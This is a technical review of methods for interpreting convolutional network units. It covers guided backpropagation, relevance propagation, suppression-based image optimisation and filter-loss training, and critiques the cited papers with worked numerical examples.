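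Switches and masks record where activations occurred, but not how strong they were. A switch sends the signal to the position in the pooling window that held the largest value. A mask lets the signal continue only through lower units that were active on this photograph. After several layers, almost any signal that enters at the top comes out along the contours of the photographed object.

The selected unit's weights affect only the first step down. Below that, the kernels, switches and masks are the same for every unit in the layer. The masks alone hold a lot of information about the photograph. In VGG-16, the masks up to conv5_3 contain about 13.5 million yes-or-no values for one image, whereas 17 are enough to identify one of that layer's 100,352 activations.

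Mahendran and Vedaldi measured how much the switches and masks add by training networks to reconstruct a photograph from another network's output, with different combinations of the two as extra input. Switches alone gave a 36% lower error than masks alone, and using both lowered the error by a further 15%. The switches therefore hold more of the image, but removing them does not solve the problem, because the combined ReLU rule still gave a recognisable object when a fixed position in each window replaced them. The sharpness of the pictures depended mostly on setting negative signals to zero during the backward pass, then on the masks, and then on the switches.

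They compare this to a known result about the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves, each with a strength and a position (its phase). If you randomise the strengths but keep the phases, the edges of the original image remain visible. Feeding a random positive signal into the reversed network gave a similar picture.

Traced pictures are still useful for finding objects. Mahendran and Vedaldi passed them to a standard segmentation algorithm and compared the results with hand-marked outlines. With AlexNet, the average IoU was 57.1% for the plain gradient, 55.6% for DeSaliNet and 48.3% for deconvolution, which barely beat the 46.3% for a fixed blurred blob. Only 215 of the 445 object categories in this test were among the 1,000 the network was trained to classify, so the pictures can help locate an object even if the network has no output for it. This fits the finding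 that the choice of unit matters little.

### How guided backpropagation recovers the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain mathematically why the pictures resemble the photograph. Their basic model has one convolutional layer with N filters, a ReLU and a layer of class scores. All weights are random, drawn independently from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation c. Write y_j for patch j of the image, w_i for the weights of filter i, and V_ijk for the weight that connects filter i at patch j to class k. For class k, guided backpropagation then adds to patch j the amount

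Σ max(0, V_ijk) · w_i · [w_i · y_j > 0],

where the sum runs over the filters and the bracket is 1 if filter i was active on the patch and 0 if not. The argument has three main steps.

1. With many filters, the sum is close to N times the average of its terms. Because V and w are independent, this average is the average of max(0, V) multiplied by the average of the masked filter. The average of max(0, V) is c/√(2π) for every class, so the choice of class no longer matters.
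2. The active filters all point to the same side as the patch. Their components at right angles to y_j cancel out on average, while their components along y_j are all positive. The masked filters therefore average to c/√(2π) times y_j/‖y_j‖, the patch scaled to length 1.
3. Each patch thus receives a scaled copy of itself. If all patches have about the same length ‖y_j‖, the overlapping copies add up to the original image, apart from effects at the borders.

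We can check step 2 with four filters of two weights each: (0.8, 0.6), (0.8, −0.6), (−0.8, 0.6) and (−0.8, −0.6). The patch (1, 0) activates the first two filters, which add up to (1.6, 0). The patch (0, 1) activates the first and third, which add up to (0, 1.2). Each sum is a scaled copy of its patch, although none of the filters closely resembles either patch.

The other two methods each lack one part of this process. The plain gradient keeps negative values of V, so the average in step 1 is zero and only noise remains. Deconvolution has no mask, so the filters average to zero. Max-pooling largely makes up for the missing mask, because the switches usually lead back to active filters. When Nie and colleagues added a pooling layer to a random network, deconvolution produced a recognisable cat instead of noise.

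The average in step 1 is accurate only if there are many filters relative to the number of weights in each. For kernels with 27 weights, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters keep the error below 0.1. A fully connected unit has a weight for every input value, so the recovery works much less well. Even with 70,000 hidden units and a shrunken image, a fully connected network gave a less clear picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

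The argument is looser for trained networks. Nie and colleagues expect patches that activate no filter, such as those without edges, to disappear and the rest of the image to remain visible. To explain why the choice of class still makes no difference, they show that the weights of two units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer have very similar histograms. This is weak evidence, because two units can have the same weights in a different order and so emphasise different parts of the image.

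Their experiments are more convincing. In one, VGG-16 had trained weights up to conv5_1 and random weights in all later layers, including conv5_3. Guided backpropagation gave almost the same picture as in the fully trained network. In another, they altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that the network classified it as a busby, a type of fur hat. The plain gradient changed greatly, but the pictures from guided backpropagation and deconvolution barely changed. Across 10,000 images, the plain gradients for two random classes also differed much more than the corresponding pictures from the other two methods.

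That last result seems to contradict Mahendran and Vedaldi, who found that the plain gradient hardly changed either. *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) likewise summarises earlier work as showing that all three methods tend to be insensitive to the class. Part of the disagreement may come from differences in measurement. Plain gradients are noisy, and two noise patterns on the same object can look alike to a person even when their pixel values differ greatly.

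These tests by Nie and colleagues all compare class scores, not hidden units. Their averaging argument should also apply to a hidden unit with many random weights, and Mahendran and Vedaldi's pool5 pictures suggest that it holds for trained units too. But if a trained unit depends mainly on a few lower units, its weights do not average out as step 1 requires. The grass pictures, in which the foreground is missing, could be such a case.

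### Starting without a photograph

Activation maximisation avoids the problem by making an optimised input instead of analysing a photograph. For a class c with score S_c, Simonyan and colleagues looked for the image I with the highest value of

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²,

where the second term keeps pixel values small. They started from an image of zeros, computed the gradient, changed the image a little in that direction and repeated the process. The same procedure works for a hidden unit.

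Mahendran and Vedaldi give two reasons why their criticism does not apply to methods of this kind. The starting image (they have random noise in mind) contains no object whose outline could appear in the result, and the switches and masks change with every update of the image.

If two units have the same activation region on a photograph of a wheel, the optimised input for one might show curved outlines and the other a dark texture, which would be good evidence that the units differ. But an optimised input shows what could activate a unit strongly, which may not be what activated it on the wheel, especially if the unit is polysemantic. People also have to recognise the pattern, and the judges in the study by Gale and colleagues saw a common object in few of AlexNet's hidden units.

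### A separate map for each unit

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, keep the photograph but trace how much each unit contributed to a particular class score. Concept Relevance Propagation builds on an earlier method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the class score and divides it among the units of the layer below, then divides their shares among the next layer, and so on down to the pixels. If unit j has relevance R_j, lower unit i receives

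R_(i←j) = (a_i · w_ij / z_j) · R_j,

where a_i is the lower unit's activation, w_ij is the weight between them and z_j is the sum of all the products a_i · w_ij for unit j. The shares add up to R_j, so the total stays the same from layer to layer.

Units U and V from the example above both have an activation of 3. If each also has a relevance of 3, U passes 6 to lower unit 1 and −3 to lower unit 3, while V passes 3 to lower unit 1 and nothing to the others. The rule therefore preserves the difference between U and V, which guided backpropagation removes.

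A normal relevance map adds together the contributions of all units. To separate them, Achtibat and colleagues pause the backward pass at a chosen layer, set the relevance of every unit except one to zero, and then continue back to the pixels. The resulting map shows only that unit's relevance, and its values add up to the unit's contribution to the class score.

The unit's map still only marks a location, so the method adds example images. These are the photographs in which the unit has the highest relevance for a class, rather than those that activate it most, with the irrelevant parts hidden using the unit's map. For a photograph of a northern flicker, a woodpecker, the ordinary map highlighted the head without indicating whether colour or shape mattered. Among the units with relevance there, one had examples that were all red, and another had examples that all contained black or brown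 eyes.

Achtibat and colleagues found a group of units with similar feature maps in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16. They examined four of these units on photographs of a remote control and a laptop. On each photograph, the four units were active in partly the same places, but their relevance for the correct class differed.

| Unit | Example images | Relevance for "remote control" | Relevance for "laptop" |
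|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | round buttons | positive | negative |
| 94 | round buttons | positive | negative |
| 357 | keyboard layouts | negative | positive |
| 446 | round and angular buttons | none | slightly negative or none |

Unit 446 turned out to be highly relevant for a third class, "typewriter keyboard".

The method separated unit 357 from units 7 and 94, although an analyst with only the feature maps might have merged them. This result is the most direct evidence in this group of methods that units with overlapping regions can be distinguished. But it comes from one group of units, whose maps were only partly similar. Units 7 and 94 also have the same description and the same signs for both classes, so they may be duplicates, or they may respond to different properties of round buttons, such as the outline and the shading.

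Achtibat and colleagues tested whether people can use such explanations. They asked 25 participants per method to judge whether a classifier was relying on a black border around its images. With the new maps and examples, participants recognised the reliance in 89% of cases and correctly ruled it out in 73%, compared with 75% and 53% for the next best method, Grad-CAM. However, the participants knew which flaw to look for, and a border is much easier to separate from the rest of an image than the colour of a button is from its shape.

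Like the effect of switching a unit off, relevance depends partly on the layers above. In another layer, Achtibat and colleagues found a unit that responds to thin white strokes. The network used it to detect watermark lettering for the class "safe", whiskers for "puma", and the web itself for "spider web". Suppose the network had two copies of this unit, one connected only to "puma" and the other only to "spider web". Their example images would show whiskers for the first and webs for the second, and an analyst could easily mistake them for detectors of two different things. Comparing their activations on both sets of images would reveal the mistake, because each copy would respond to both whiskers and webs.

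## Keeping one kernel active while suppressing the others

Zhuang and colleagues alter the photograph instead of working backwards through the network from the original, as the tracing methods do. They look for an image on which the chosen unit has the same feature map as before, while all the other units in its layer are as inactive as possible. If such an image exists, the chosen unit can be active without the units that shared its region, so it must respond to something that they don't. Zhuang and colleagues go further and take what remains in the image to be the feature that activated the unit in the photograph.

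### Three losses

Write F_j for the feature map of unit j on the photograph and F̂_j for its map on the altered image X̂. If i is the chosen unit, gradient descent changes the pixels of X̂ to reduce three losses:

- The preservation loss, L_p = ‖F̂_i − F_i‖₂ / (W · H · ‖F_i‖₂), measures how far the chosen unit's map has moved from the original.
- The suppression loss, L_s = Σ ‖F̂_j‖₁ / (W · H · Σ ‖F_j‖₁), with both sums over all units except i, measures how much activity is left in the rest of the layer.
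- The regularisation loss, L_r = ‖X̂‖₁ / (W₀ · H₀), measures the size of the pixel values.

W and H are the width and height of the feature maps, and W₀ and H₀ are those of the image. The norm ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values, and ‖·‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squares. The total loss is L_p + αL_s + βL_r, where α and β weight the last two terms.

The preservation loss uses the L2 norm because it penalises large errors more than the L1 norm does. If a feature map is wrong by 2 at one position, or by 0.5 at each of four positions, the L1 norm of the error is 2 in both cases, but the L2 norm is 2 in the first case and 1 in the second. The suppression loss uses the L1 norm to allow a few strong activations in other units, since the feature that activates the chosen unit may activate some of them too. The convolutional layers filter out faint noise, so many images that differ only in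 such noise produce nearly the same feature maps. The regularisation loss therefore penalises the L1 norm of the pixels, which removes the noise but still allows some non-zero patches.

Zhuang and colleagues state that suppression assumes every irrelevant feature activates at least one other unit in the layer. If a feature activates no other unit, only the penalty on pixel values can remove it.

They started the optimisation with a learning rate of 10 and halved it whenever the loss had not fallen for about 50 iterations. Every run converged within 10,000 iterations. They report setting both coefficients to 1, which is hard to reconcile with the published formulas. If a blank image silences every unit, its total loss is 1/(W · H), or about 0.005 in conv5_3. Another image can have a lower total loss only if its regularisation loss is below that value, so it must be almost blank too if pixel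 values run from 0 to 1. The experiments presumably used a different scaling, so anyone who repeats them will need to tune the coefficients.

### The test on VGG-16

Zhuang and colleagues tested the method on a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They picked four random units from the last convolutional layer in each of the network's five blocks, and 180 random images for each unit. The baselines were deconvolution, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Zhuang and colleagues fed the pictures these methods produced back into the network as if they were photographs.

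The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the chosen unit's new map with the original one and equals 1 if they are identical. The mean squared error (MSE) compares all the other maps with zero, so lower values mean better suppression. Each cell below gives the SSIM, then the MSE.

| Block | Zhuang and colleagues | LRP | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 / 0.25 | 0.43 / 0.16 | 0.58 / 0.54 | 0.21 / 0.67 |
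| 2 | 0.92 / 0.55 | 0.18 / 0.56 | 0.54 / 2.24 | 0.14 / 1.51 |
| 3 | 0.83 / 0.34 | 0.14 / 1.51 | 0.45 / 4.25 | 0.22 / 2.88 |
| 4 | 0.77 / 0.07 | 0.17 / 1.02 | 0.20 / 2.10 | 0.19 / 1.67 |
| 5 | 0.79 / 0.07 | 0.14 / 0.27 | 0.11 / 0.39 | 0.14 / 0.39 |

The new method preserved the chosen map far better than LRP in every block. LRP suppressed the other units better in Block 1 (an error of 0.16 against 0.25), and the two methods were nearly equal in Block 2. A low error means little unless similarity is also high, because a blank image would suppress the other units too.

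The comparison is not really fair to the baselines, because both scores measure what the new method optimises. The baselines make pictures for people to look at and are not designed to reproduce an activation. The error also depends on contrast. Doubling a picture's contrast would roughly quadruple the squared activations, and Zhuang and colleagues do not say how they scaled the baselines' pictures.

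Their ablation, in which they removed one loss at a time, shows how directly the scores follow from the losses.

| Losses used | SSIM, chosen unit | MSE, other units |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation and suppression | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Preservation and regularisation | 0.89 | 2.66 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.25 |

The scores in the last row match the averages over the five blocks, so this experiment probably covered the same layers. Over those blocks, the baselines' errors average 0.70 for LRP, 1.42 for guided backpropagation and 1.90 for deconvolution, so without the suppression loss, the optimised images activated the other units more than any baseline's images did. The scores confirm that the optimisation works, but they do not measure whether people can identify the right feature from the resulting image.

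The error also averages over every other unit in the layer, and conv5_3 has 511 others. If 510 of them had zero activation and the one that shares the region still had a mean squared activation of 10, the error would be only 0.02. To separate two particular units, an analyst has to look at the second unit's own map.

### Low error in deep layers

Zhuang and colleagues think the low errors in Blocks 4 and 5 suggest that units in deeper layers respond to more distinct features, which makes it easier to activate one unit without the others. Deep layers are also less active in general. In *Network Trimming* (2016), Hu, Peng and colleagues measured how often units in VGG-16 output exactly zero on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Their figures for the same five layers appear below, next to the errors of the new method and of LRP, the baseline with the lowest error in every block.

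| Layer | Activations equal to zero | MSE, Zhuang and colleagues | MSE, LRP | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1_2 | 31% | 0.25 | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| conv2_2 | 52% | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.0 |
| conv3_3 | 70% | 0.34 | 1.51 | 0.23 |
| conv4_3 | 87% | 0.07 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| conv5_3 | 93% | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

From Block 3 to Block 5, the new method's error falls by a factor of 4.9. The baselines' errors fall by factors of 5.6 to 10.9, although those methods don't suppress other units. Most of the improvement therefore probably reflects lower activity. In Block 4, however, the new method's error falls much faster than LRP's. Zhuang and colleagues' explanation therefore has some support in Block 4 but very little in Block 5.

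A better reference would be the other units' activity on the original photographs. The suppression loss already divides by this activity, so reporting the loss's final value for each layer would have provided this comparison.

Errors in Blocks 4 and 5 also vary widely. The squared error has a mean of 0.07 in both blocks, but a standard deviation of 0.46. Since a squared error can't be negative, a few cases must have been much worse than the rest. For example, an error of about 3.1 in 2.3% of cases and zero in the others would give the same mean and standard deviation. These failures might be the most interesting cases for shared regions, because suppression should fail when another unit responds to the same feature.

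### Two units and two colours

The paper's main example is the pair of units from the first section whose maps were almost identical on one photograph. The optimised images for the two units contained different colours, and each closely reproduced its unit's original map. The baselines gave roughly the same image for both units. Zhuang and colleagues then repeated the procedure on several photographs with other content and on an artificial image with a wide range of colours. For each unit, the optimised images showed the same colour every time.

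This is good evidence that the two units differ, and the repeated results are unlikely to be an accident of one photograph. But this is only one pair, and Zhuang and colleagues don't report how many pairs they tried or how often the method separated them. Colour is also an easy case, because changing a colour can leave every outline in place. They don't show two units that share a region because one responds to an object's texture and the other to its shape, and they acknowledge that units in higher layers are harder to interpret.

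The artificial image is a simpler test because it requires no optimisation. It has different colours in different places, so two units that respond to different colours should have different activation regions on it. The optimised inputs are still useful for suggesting that colour is the property to vary.

Another of their examples shows that an optimised image can capture only part of what a unit responds to. On the artificial image, one unit was active in red, orange and yellow areas. The optimised input showed orange, as did deconvolution, while LRP showed a wider mix of colours and guided backpropagation showed purple. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that the unit responds specifically to orange, which they describe as the component common to the whole active area. But the unit's map shows that red and yellow areas activate it too. Those areas may also activate other units more strongly,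 in which case suppressing the other units would favour orange even if this unit had no special preference for it.

They note that there is no ground truth for what a unit responds to, but the weights come close to providing one in the first layer, where each kernel has only 27, applied directly to the red, green and blue values of nine pixels. One of their examples is a first-layer unit whose optimised image was purely green. They could have checked this result against the unit's weights, but they do not report doing so.

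### What suppression does to the two-input example

The example with colour and edge shows how the optimised image can mislead. Unit A has the weights (1, 1) for colour and edge, and unit B has (0, 1). Suppose that neither strength can be negative, and set α to 1 and β to 0.1. To interpret A, the method compares patches such as these:

| Patch (colour, edge) | A | B | L_p | L_s | L_r | Total loss |
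|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the original | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.2 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2.2 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The best patch is (2, 0), which keeps A at 2 and makes B inactive. This shows that A can be active without B, so the two units do not respond to the same feature. But someone looking only at this patch would conclude that A responds to colour alone, when A gives edges the same weight. The original patch had half as much colour, and its edge contributed the other half of A's activation.

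This can happen because none of the three losses compares the new pixels with the photograph. They use only the photograph's feature maps, so the optimisation can replace one cause of an activation with another. The optimised image shows a pattern that activates A without B, which may not be the pattern that activated A in the photograph.

When we keep B at 1 and suppress A, the best patch is (0, 1), which correctly shows an edge, but A still outputs 1. A's output can't fall to zero because every edge that activates B also activates A.

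If B is an exact copy of A, with the same weights (1, 1), both units give the same output on every patch, so no setting can keep one active while suppressing the other. With α = 1, the blank patch has the lowest loss and both units are inactive, while with α = 0.5, both output 2. In a real layer, the copy would be one of hundreds of other units and would add little to the suppression loss, so it would probably stay active while many of the others became inactive.

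A persistent second map is therefore a sign of duplication, as long as the analyst runs the test in both directions. Adding C, the colour unit with the weights (1, 0), gives three kinds of pair:

| Pair | Keep the first, silence the second | Keep the second, silence the first |
|---|---|---|
| A and a copy of A | fails | fails |
| A (colour and edge) and B (edge) | works | fails |
| C (colour) and B (edge) | works | works |

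Zhuang and colleagues suppress all the other kernels in the layer at once, which makes failures harder to interpret. If the layer contains A, B and C, then B and C together output 2 on any patch that keeps A at 2. No patch isolates A, even though A is not a copy of B or C, and the patches (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) are all equally good. Suppressing only the unit that shares A's region would avoid this problem. In a deep network, a run could also fail because gradient descent missed a solution, so a failed run is weaker evidence than a successful one.

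### Several images for one activation

Real units have ties of this kind too. When Zhuang and colleagues varied the weight of the regularisation loss, they obtained several images for the same unit and photograph. The images had features in common but looked clearly different, and all produced nearly the same map for the unit. They suggest that the unit may tolerate some variation in its input, but leave open whether all the visible content of an optimised image affects the unit's response or only part of it.

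Tolerance is a plausible explanation, because similar results occur in a model whose tolerance is known in advance. *Beyond Pixels* (2025) optimised images for a model of a complex cell, a type of neuron in the visual cortex that responds to stripes of a certain orientation wherever the light and dark bands fall. Different random starting points produced stripes in different positions. Each image was a correct solution, but any one of them alone would have suggested that the stripes' position mattered. The variation between them showed that the cell ignores it.

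One optimised image per unit is not enough to show that colour matters to two units with a shared region. The evidence is much stronger if each unit has a set of images in which only the colour stays constant. Varying a loss coefficient is a limited way to produce such a set because it changes the trade-off between the losses as well as the image.

### Contrasting groups of units

Neuroscientists had already tried to activate one neuron while suppressing others. In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) used a neural network to design images meant to control activity at individual recording sites in V4, a mid-level area of the monkey visual system. They reported more independent control than had been achieved before, though it was "not yet perfect".

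Burg, Zenkel and colleagues (2024), in *Most discriminative stimuli for functional cell type clustering*, explain why suppressing every other neuron often fails: some of the others belong to the same functional type and respond in a similar way. Their solution is to contrast groups of neurons. They look for an image x that maximises

J_c = log [ exp(r_c(x)/τ) / ((1/K) Σ exp(r_k(x)/τ)) ],

where r_k is the average response of group k, the sum runs over all K groups, and τ controls how heavily responses in other groups count against the image. If all groups respond equally, J_c is zero. If only group c responds strongly, J_c approaches log K. For two groups that consist of a unit and its copy, J_c is zero on every image, so this score detects exact duplicates directly.

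Since nobody knows the groups in advance, the algorithm finds them along with the images:

1. Assign the neurons to groups at random.
2. Optimise one image (or short video) for each group.
3. Move each neuron to the group whose image activates it most, and repeat from step 2 until no neuron moves.
4. Try splitting each group, and keep the split if it raises the average J_c.

Burg and colleagues ran the algorithm on "digital twins", networks that predict how recorded neurons would respond to new images. For 2,448 mouse retina cells, which earlier research had sorted into 17 types, the algorithm found seven groups that largely followed the known families. One optimised video revealed a cell type's strong response to colour contrast, which researchers had noticed only after years of studying that type. In V4, where the true types are unknown, two runs from different starting points both produced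 12 groups, but the two groupings matched only moderately (0.53 on an index where 1 means identical and 0 is expected by chance).

The method also grouped cells that prefer a direction of motion with otherwise similar cells that don't, because the digital twin reproduced direction preferences poorly. The method can only find differences that the model reproduces. This is less of a problem in a convolutional network, where the analyst can run the actual units, so an obvious extension would be to group the units first and then optimise images for each group, though Burg and colleagues did not test this.

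Grouping also assumes that units fall into distinct types. *Learning to cluster neuronal function* (2025) presents evidence that excitatory neurons in the mouse visual cortex form a continuum instead. The curve units in InceptionV1 also seem to form a continuum.

Suppose each curve unit outputs 1 at its preferred angle, its output falls steadily to zero 45 degrees away, and the preferred angles are 36 degrees apart. A curve halfway between two units' preferred angles makes both output 0.6. If fading a curve reduces every output in proportion, a fainter curve at the first unit's preferred angle also makes that unit output 0.6, while its two neighbours output only 0.12. Suppressing the other units would therefore favour the faint, rotated curve. This curve correctly shows what the unit specialises in, but the photograph contained no curve at that angle.

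### Leaving the other units as they were

An image can also raise one unit's activity while the others keep their original values. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, the last stage of the monkey's main pathway for recognising objects. The researchers recorded responses to photographs on one day and fitted a network model to the recordings overnight. They then used the model to design small changes to new photographs, and showed the original and changed versions to the same animals the next day.

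In one experiment with seven recording sites, researchers used 50 photographs to target three of the sites in turn. Activity at the targeted sites rose by 5.4, 3.8 and 3.5 standard deviations on average, while activity at the other sites typically changed very little. Four further experiments targeted combinations of sites. In these, the intended effect averaged 2.7 standard deviations, about 2.5 times the size of the side effects. The model predicted larger intended effects and fewer side effects than the animals showed.

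This is a stronger test than the scores on VGG-16, because the brain responses were not part of the optimisation. But it covered only seven to ten sites at a time. The images are also of little use for interpretation, because Gaziv and colleagues describe the changes as diverse, dependent on the starting photograph and nearly imperceptible. An image can therefore target one site selectively without showing a person which feature is responsible. The regularisation loss of Zhuang and colleagues reduces noise but does not guarantee that the remaining pattern is meaningful to people.

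*Feature Accentuation* (2024) puts readability first. Starting from a photograph x₀, it looks for the image x that maximises

f(x) − λ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖,

where f is the activation of the chosen unit and h is the list of activations in an early layer. The second term keeps the image close to the photograph as the network processes it. At each step, the method applies 16 random combinations of cropping and noise to both images, which discourages patterns that work only at one exact position. There is no term for the other units in the layer.

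The three goals lead to different results in the two-input example. Starting from the patch (1, 1), with the smallest possible change for accentuation, they are:

| Goal | Patch for A | Patch for B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the unit's activation and silence the other unit | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Raise the unit by 1 and hold the other steady | (2, 1) | (0, 2) |
| Raise the unit by 1 and ignore the other | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 2) |

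Only the last goal shows that A gives colour and edge equal weight. The other two exaggerate the difference between the units. But accentuation strengthens the edge in both patches, so a person could easily call both units edge detectors. An analyst with a shared region needs both methods, because suppression is better for finding out whether two units differ and accentuation is better for finding out what each responds to.

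To illustrate the problem, *Feature Accentuation* uses a photograph of an iguana that activates several class scores of InceptionV1. Heat maps show where the evidence for each class lies, and accentuation turns the same animal into a different example for each class. The method can also add features that were never there. When the researchers accentuated the classes that the iguana suppressed most, the picture changed substantially and showed signs of a school bus. They therefore recommend masking the parts of the result that had no influence on the unit in the original photograph. Such a mask can't separate two features at the same place, so accentuation can still add false features within a shared region.

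The paper also describes an experiment on whether the images help people predict a unit's behaviour. Participants saw an image that activated a unit strongly but looked unlike the unit's usual examples, then chose which of two similar images would also activate it. They found this very hard even with help, choosing correctly 58.4% of the time with accentuation, 55.9% with the unit's most activating photographs and 50.3% with no explanation, where guessing would give 50%. The paper reports a significant advantage for accentuation (p = 0.021), but the standard errors are about 5 percentage points and the gain over the photographs is only 2.5.

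*VITAL* (2025), by Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, uses the statistics of real photographs and measures of which information matters to the network to avoid the repetitive patterns of earlier optimised inputs. Clearer images should make these comparisons easier, although *VITAL* is designed to explain units, not to contrast them.

Two units can also differ in what reduces their activity, which an image of what excites them won't show. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha and colleagues, 2024) separates the positive and negative contributions to one activation and optimises an image for each. In some photographs, both kinds of contribution to a curve unit in InceptionV1 came from the same position. Of units U and V from the previous section, only U has a negative contribution, so only U would get an image of what reduces its activity. Hamblin and colleagues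 warn that superposition can produce large positive and negative contributions even when the photograph contains nothing relevant to the unit.

### Testing the interpretation on new images

An analyst can use an optimised image to guess what a unit responds to, such as the colour orange. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) tests such guesses for neurons in the monkey visual cortex. Researchers first describe a neuron's preferred feature in words. A language model then writes 15 prompts that keep this feature and vary the features thought not to affect the neuron's response, and an image generator turns the prompts into pictures. The researchers shift, rotate and rescale each picture, and keep the version with the highest predicted response. They do the same with random images, so that the search doesn't give the generated pictures an advantage in the comparison.

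The same procedure would be a useful check on Zhuang and colleagues' two colour units. If one responds to orange and the other to blue, new pictures of orange objects in many shapes and textures should activate only the first. If some orange objects left it inactive, the description "responds to orange" would be too broad. This test would also reveal the error in the two-input example, because edges without colour would activate A but not a pure colour unit.

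Real photographs can also provide the contrast. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) pairs each strongly activating image with a similar one on which the unit's activation is below its average. A model that processes both images and text then describes what the strongly activating images contain that the others lack. For the rubber unit from the wheel example, the others might include wooden cartwheels, which would suggest that the unit responds to rubber rather than wheels. This method works only if the dataset contains such images. Two units with identical activations on the whole dataset would still get the same description, so separating them requires newly made images.

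## Training filters to respond to separate object parts

The methods so far analyse a network after training. Researchers can also change the training to make the units easier to interpret. If each unit in a layer responded to one object part, and no two units responded to the same part, the units would share few activation regions. The best-known attempt is designed to make each unit respond to one part, but not to keep different units from responding to the same part.

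### Templates with a single peak

*Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and Zhu, 2017) adds a loss, called the filter loss, to the units in a high convolutional layer. This loss trains each unit to respond to one part of one kind of object, such as a cat's head, without part labels.

The loss compares a unit's feature map with a set of templates. These are grids of the same size, n by n, and each describes where the activity should be if the part lies at a particular cell. In the template for one cell, the value at a cell d steps away (horizontal plus vertical steps) is

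t = τ · max(1 − βd/n, −1),

where τ is a small positive constant and β is 4. There is one such template for every cell, plus a negative template for images without the part, which has the value −τ everywhere. On a 14 by 14 grid, like that of VGG-16's last convolutional layer, a template is positive up to three steps from its centre. That covers 25 of the 196 cells, and all the others are negative.

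To measure how well a map x fits a template T, multiply the values in matching cells and add up the products. Call the sum s(x, T). The loss turns it into a probability, p(x|T) = exp(s(x, T)) / Z_T, where Z_T is the sum of the exponentials over all the unit's maps. The filter loss is then

Loss = −Σ p(T) Σ p(x|T) · log [p(x|T) / p(x)],

where the first sum runs over the templates and the second over the maps. Without the minus sign, this is the mutual information between maps and templates, or how much the map narrows down where the part is and whether it is there at all. In the published settings all n² + 1 templates are equally likely in advance, so on a 14 by 14 grid the most a map could provide is log₂ 197, or 7.6 bits. A map with two equal peaks provides less, because it leaves two locations open.

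During training, gradient descent changes the activation at each cell in proportion to

t · p(T) · p(x|T) · log [p(x|T) / p(x)].

T is the template centred on the map's highest activation or, if the image shows another kind of object, the negative template. (The gradient appears without its minus sign in the main text, but with it in the derivation in the longer account.) Only t differs from cell to cell. The logarithm is positive if the map fits T better than it fits the templates on average. When it is positive, activations near the peak rise and distant ones fall.

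### A cat on a small grid

On a 4 by 4 grid, 1 − 4d/4 equals 1 at the centre, 0 one step away and −1 two steps away. Suppose a unit's map has activations of 5 and 2 on a cat's head and 3 on a paw.

```
Feature map       Template for the peak, in units of τ
0  0  0  0        -1   0  -1  -1
0  5  2  0         0   1   0  -1
0  0  0  0        -1   0  -1  -1
0  0  0  3        -1  -1  -1  -1
```

The fit is 5 × 1 + 2 × 0 − 3 × 1 = 2. The template centred on the paw gives 3 − 5 − 2 = −4, and the negative template gives −10. If every training step changes each activation by half its template value, then after six steps the head is at 8, its neighbour is still at 2 and the paw is at 0. If the unit were assigned to cats and the photograph showed a sheep instead, all three activations would fall.

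The network also has a mask layer, separate from the loss. It multiplies each map by the template for its peak and sets negative results to zero. In the original map, this immediately removes the activity on the paw and leaves only the cell with the 5. The mask applies during both training and testing, so later layers never receive the activity on the paw.

### How much cleaner the regions are

Zhang and colleagues modified four older classifiers so that the top two layers, one of them new, had masks and filter losses, then trained these networks on animals. Their first test uses Network Dissection's activation regions and measures how often a unit's region has an IoU above 0.2 with a labelled part, such as the head or torso. A unit's score is its rate for the part it matches most often. In networks that each recognise one animal, the average score rose from 0.495 to 0.770 for VGG-16 and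 from 0.348 to 0.654 for AlexNet.

The second test, location instability, measures how much the distance from a unit's peak to a landmark, such as the animal's head, varies across images. It is the standard deviation of that distance divided by the image diagonal, and it requires no outlines. If a unit always responds to the shoulder, the distance should stay about the same. For VGG-16 on thirty kinds of animal, instability fell from 0.144 to 0.085, or from about 46 pixels to 27 in an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

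Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) separated the possible causes in their longer account, *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*. The figures below are for location instability on another dataset, with six kinds of animal.

| Network | Original | With an extra ordinary layer | With masks only | With masks and filter loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.140 | 0.136 | 0.089 | 0.088 |
| VGG-16 | 0.139 | 0.125 | 0.094 | 0.096 |
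| VGG-M | 0.141 | 0.133 | 0.090 | 0.088 |
| VGG-S | 0.139 | 0.127 | 0.090 | 0.089 |

The masks account for almost all of the improvement, and adding the loss slightly worsened the result in VGG-16. The loss helped more in the lower of the two modified layers, where VGG-16's instability on the same animals was 0.139 originally, 0.134 with only the masks, and 0.126 with both the masks and the loss.

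Zhang and colleagues also measured the loss's effect before masking by calculating the share of a unit's activation that falls inside the positive part of its template. That share is 5/10 in the cat example. In VGG-16, it averaged 0.37 without the loss and 0.57 with it. The loss therefore concentrates the activation, but about 43% of it still lies away from the peak until the mask removes it.

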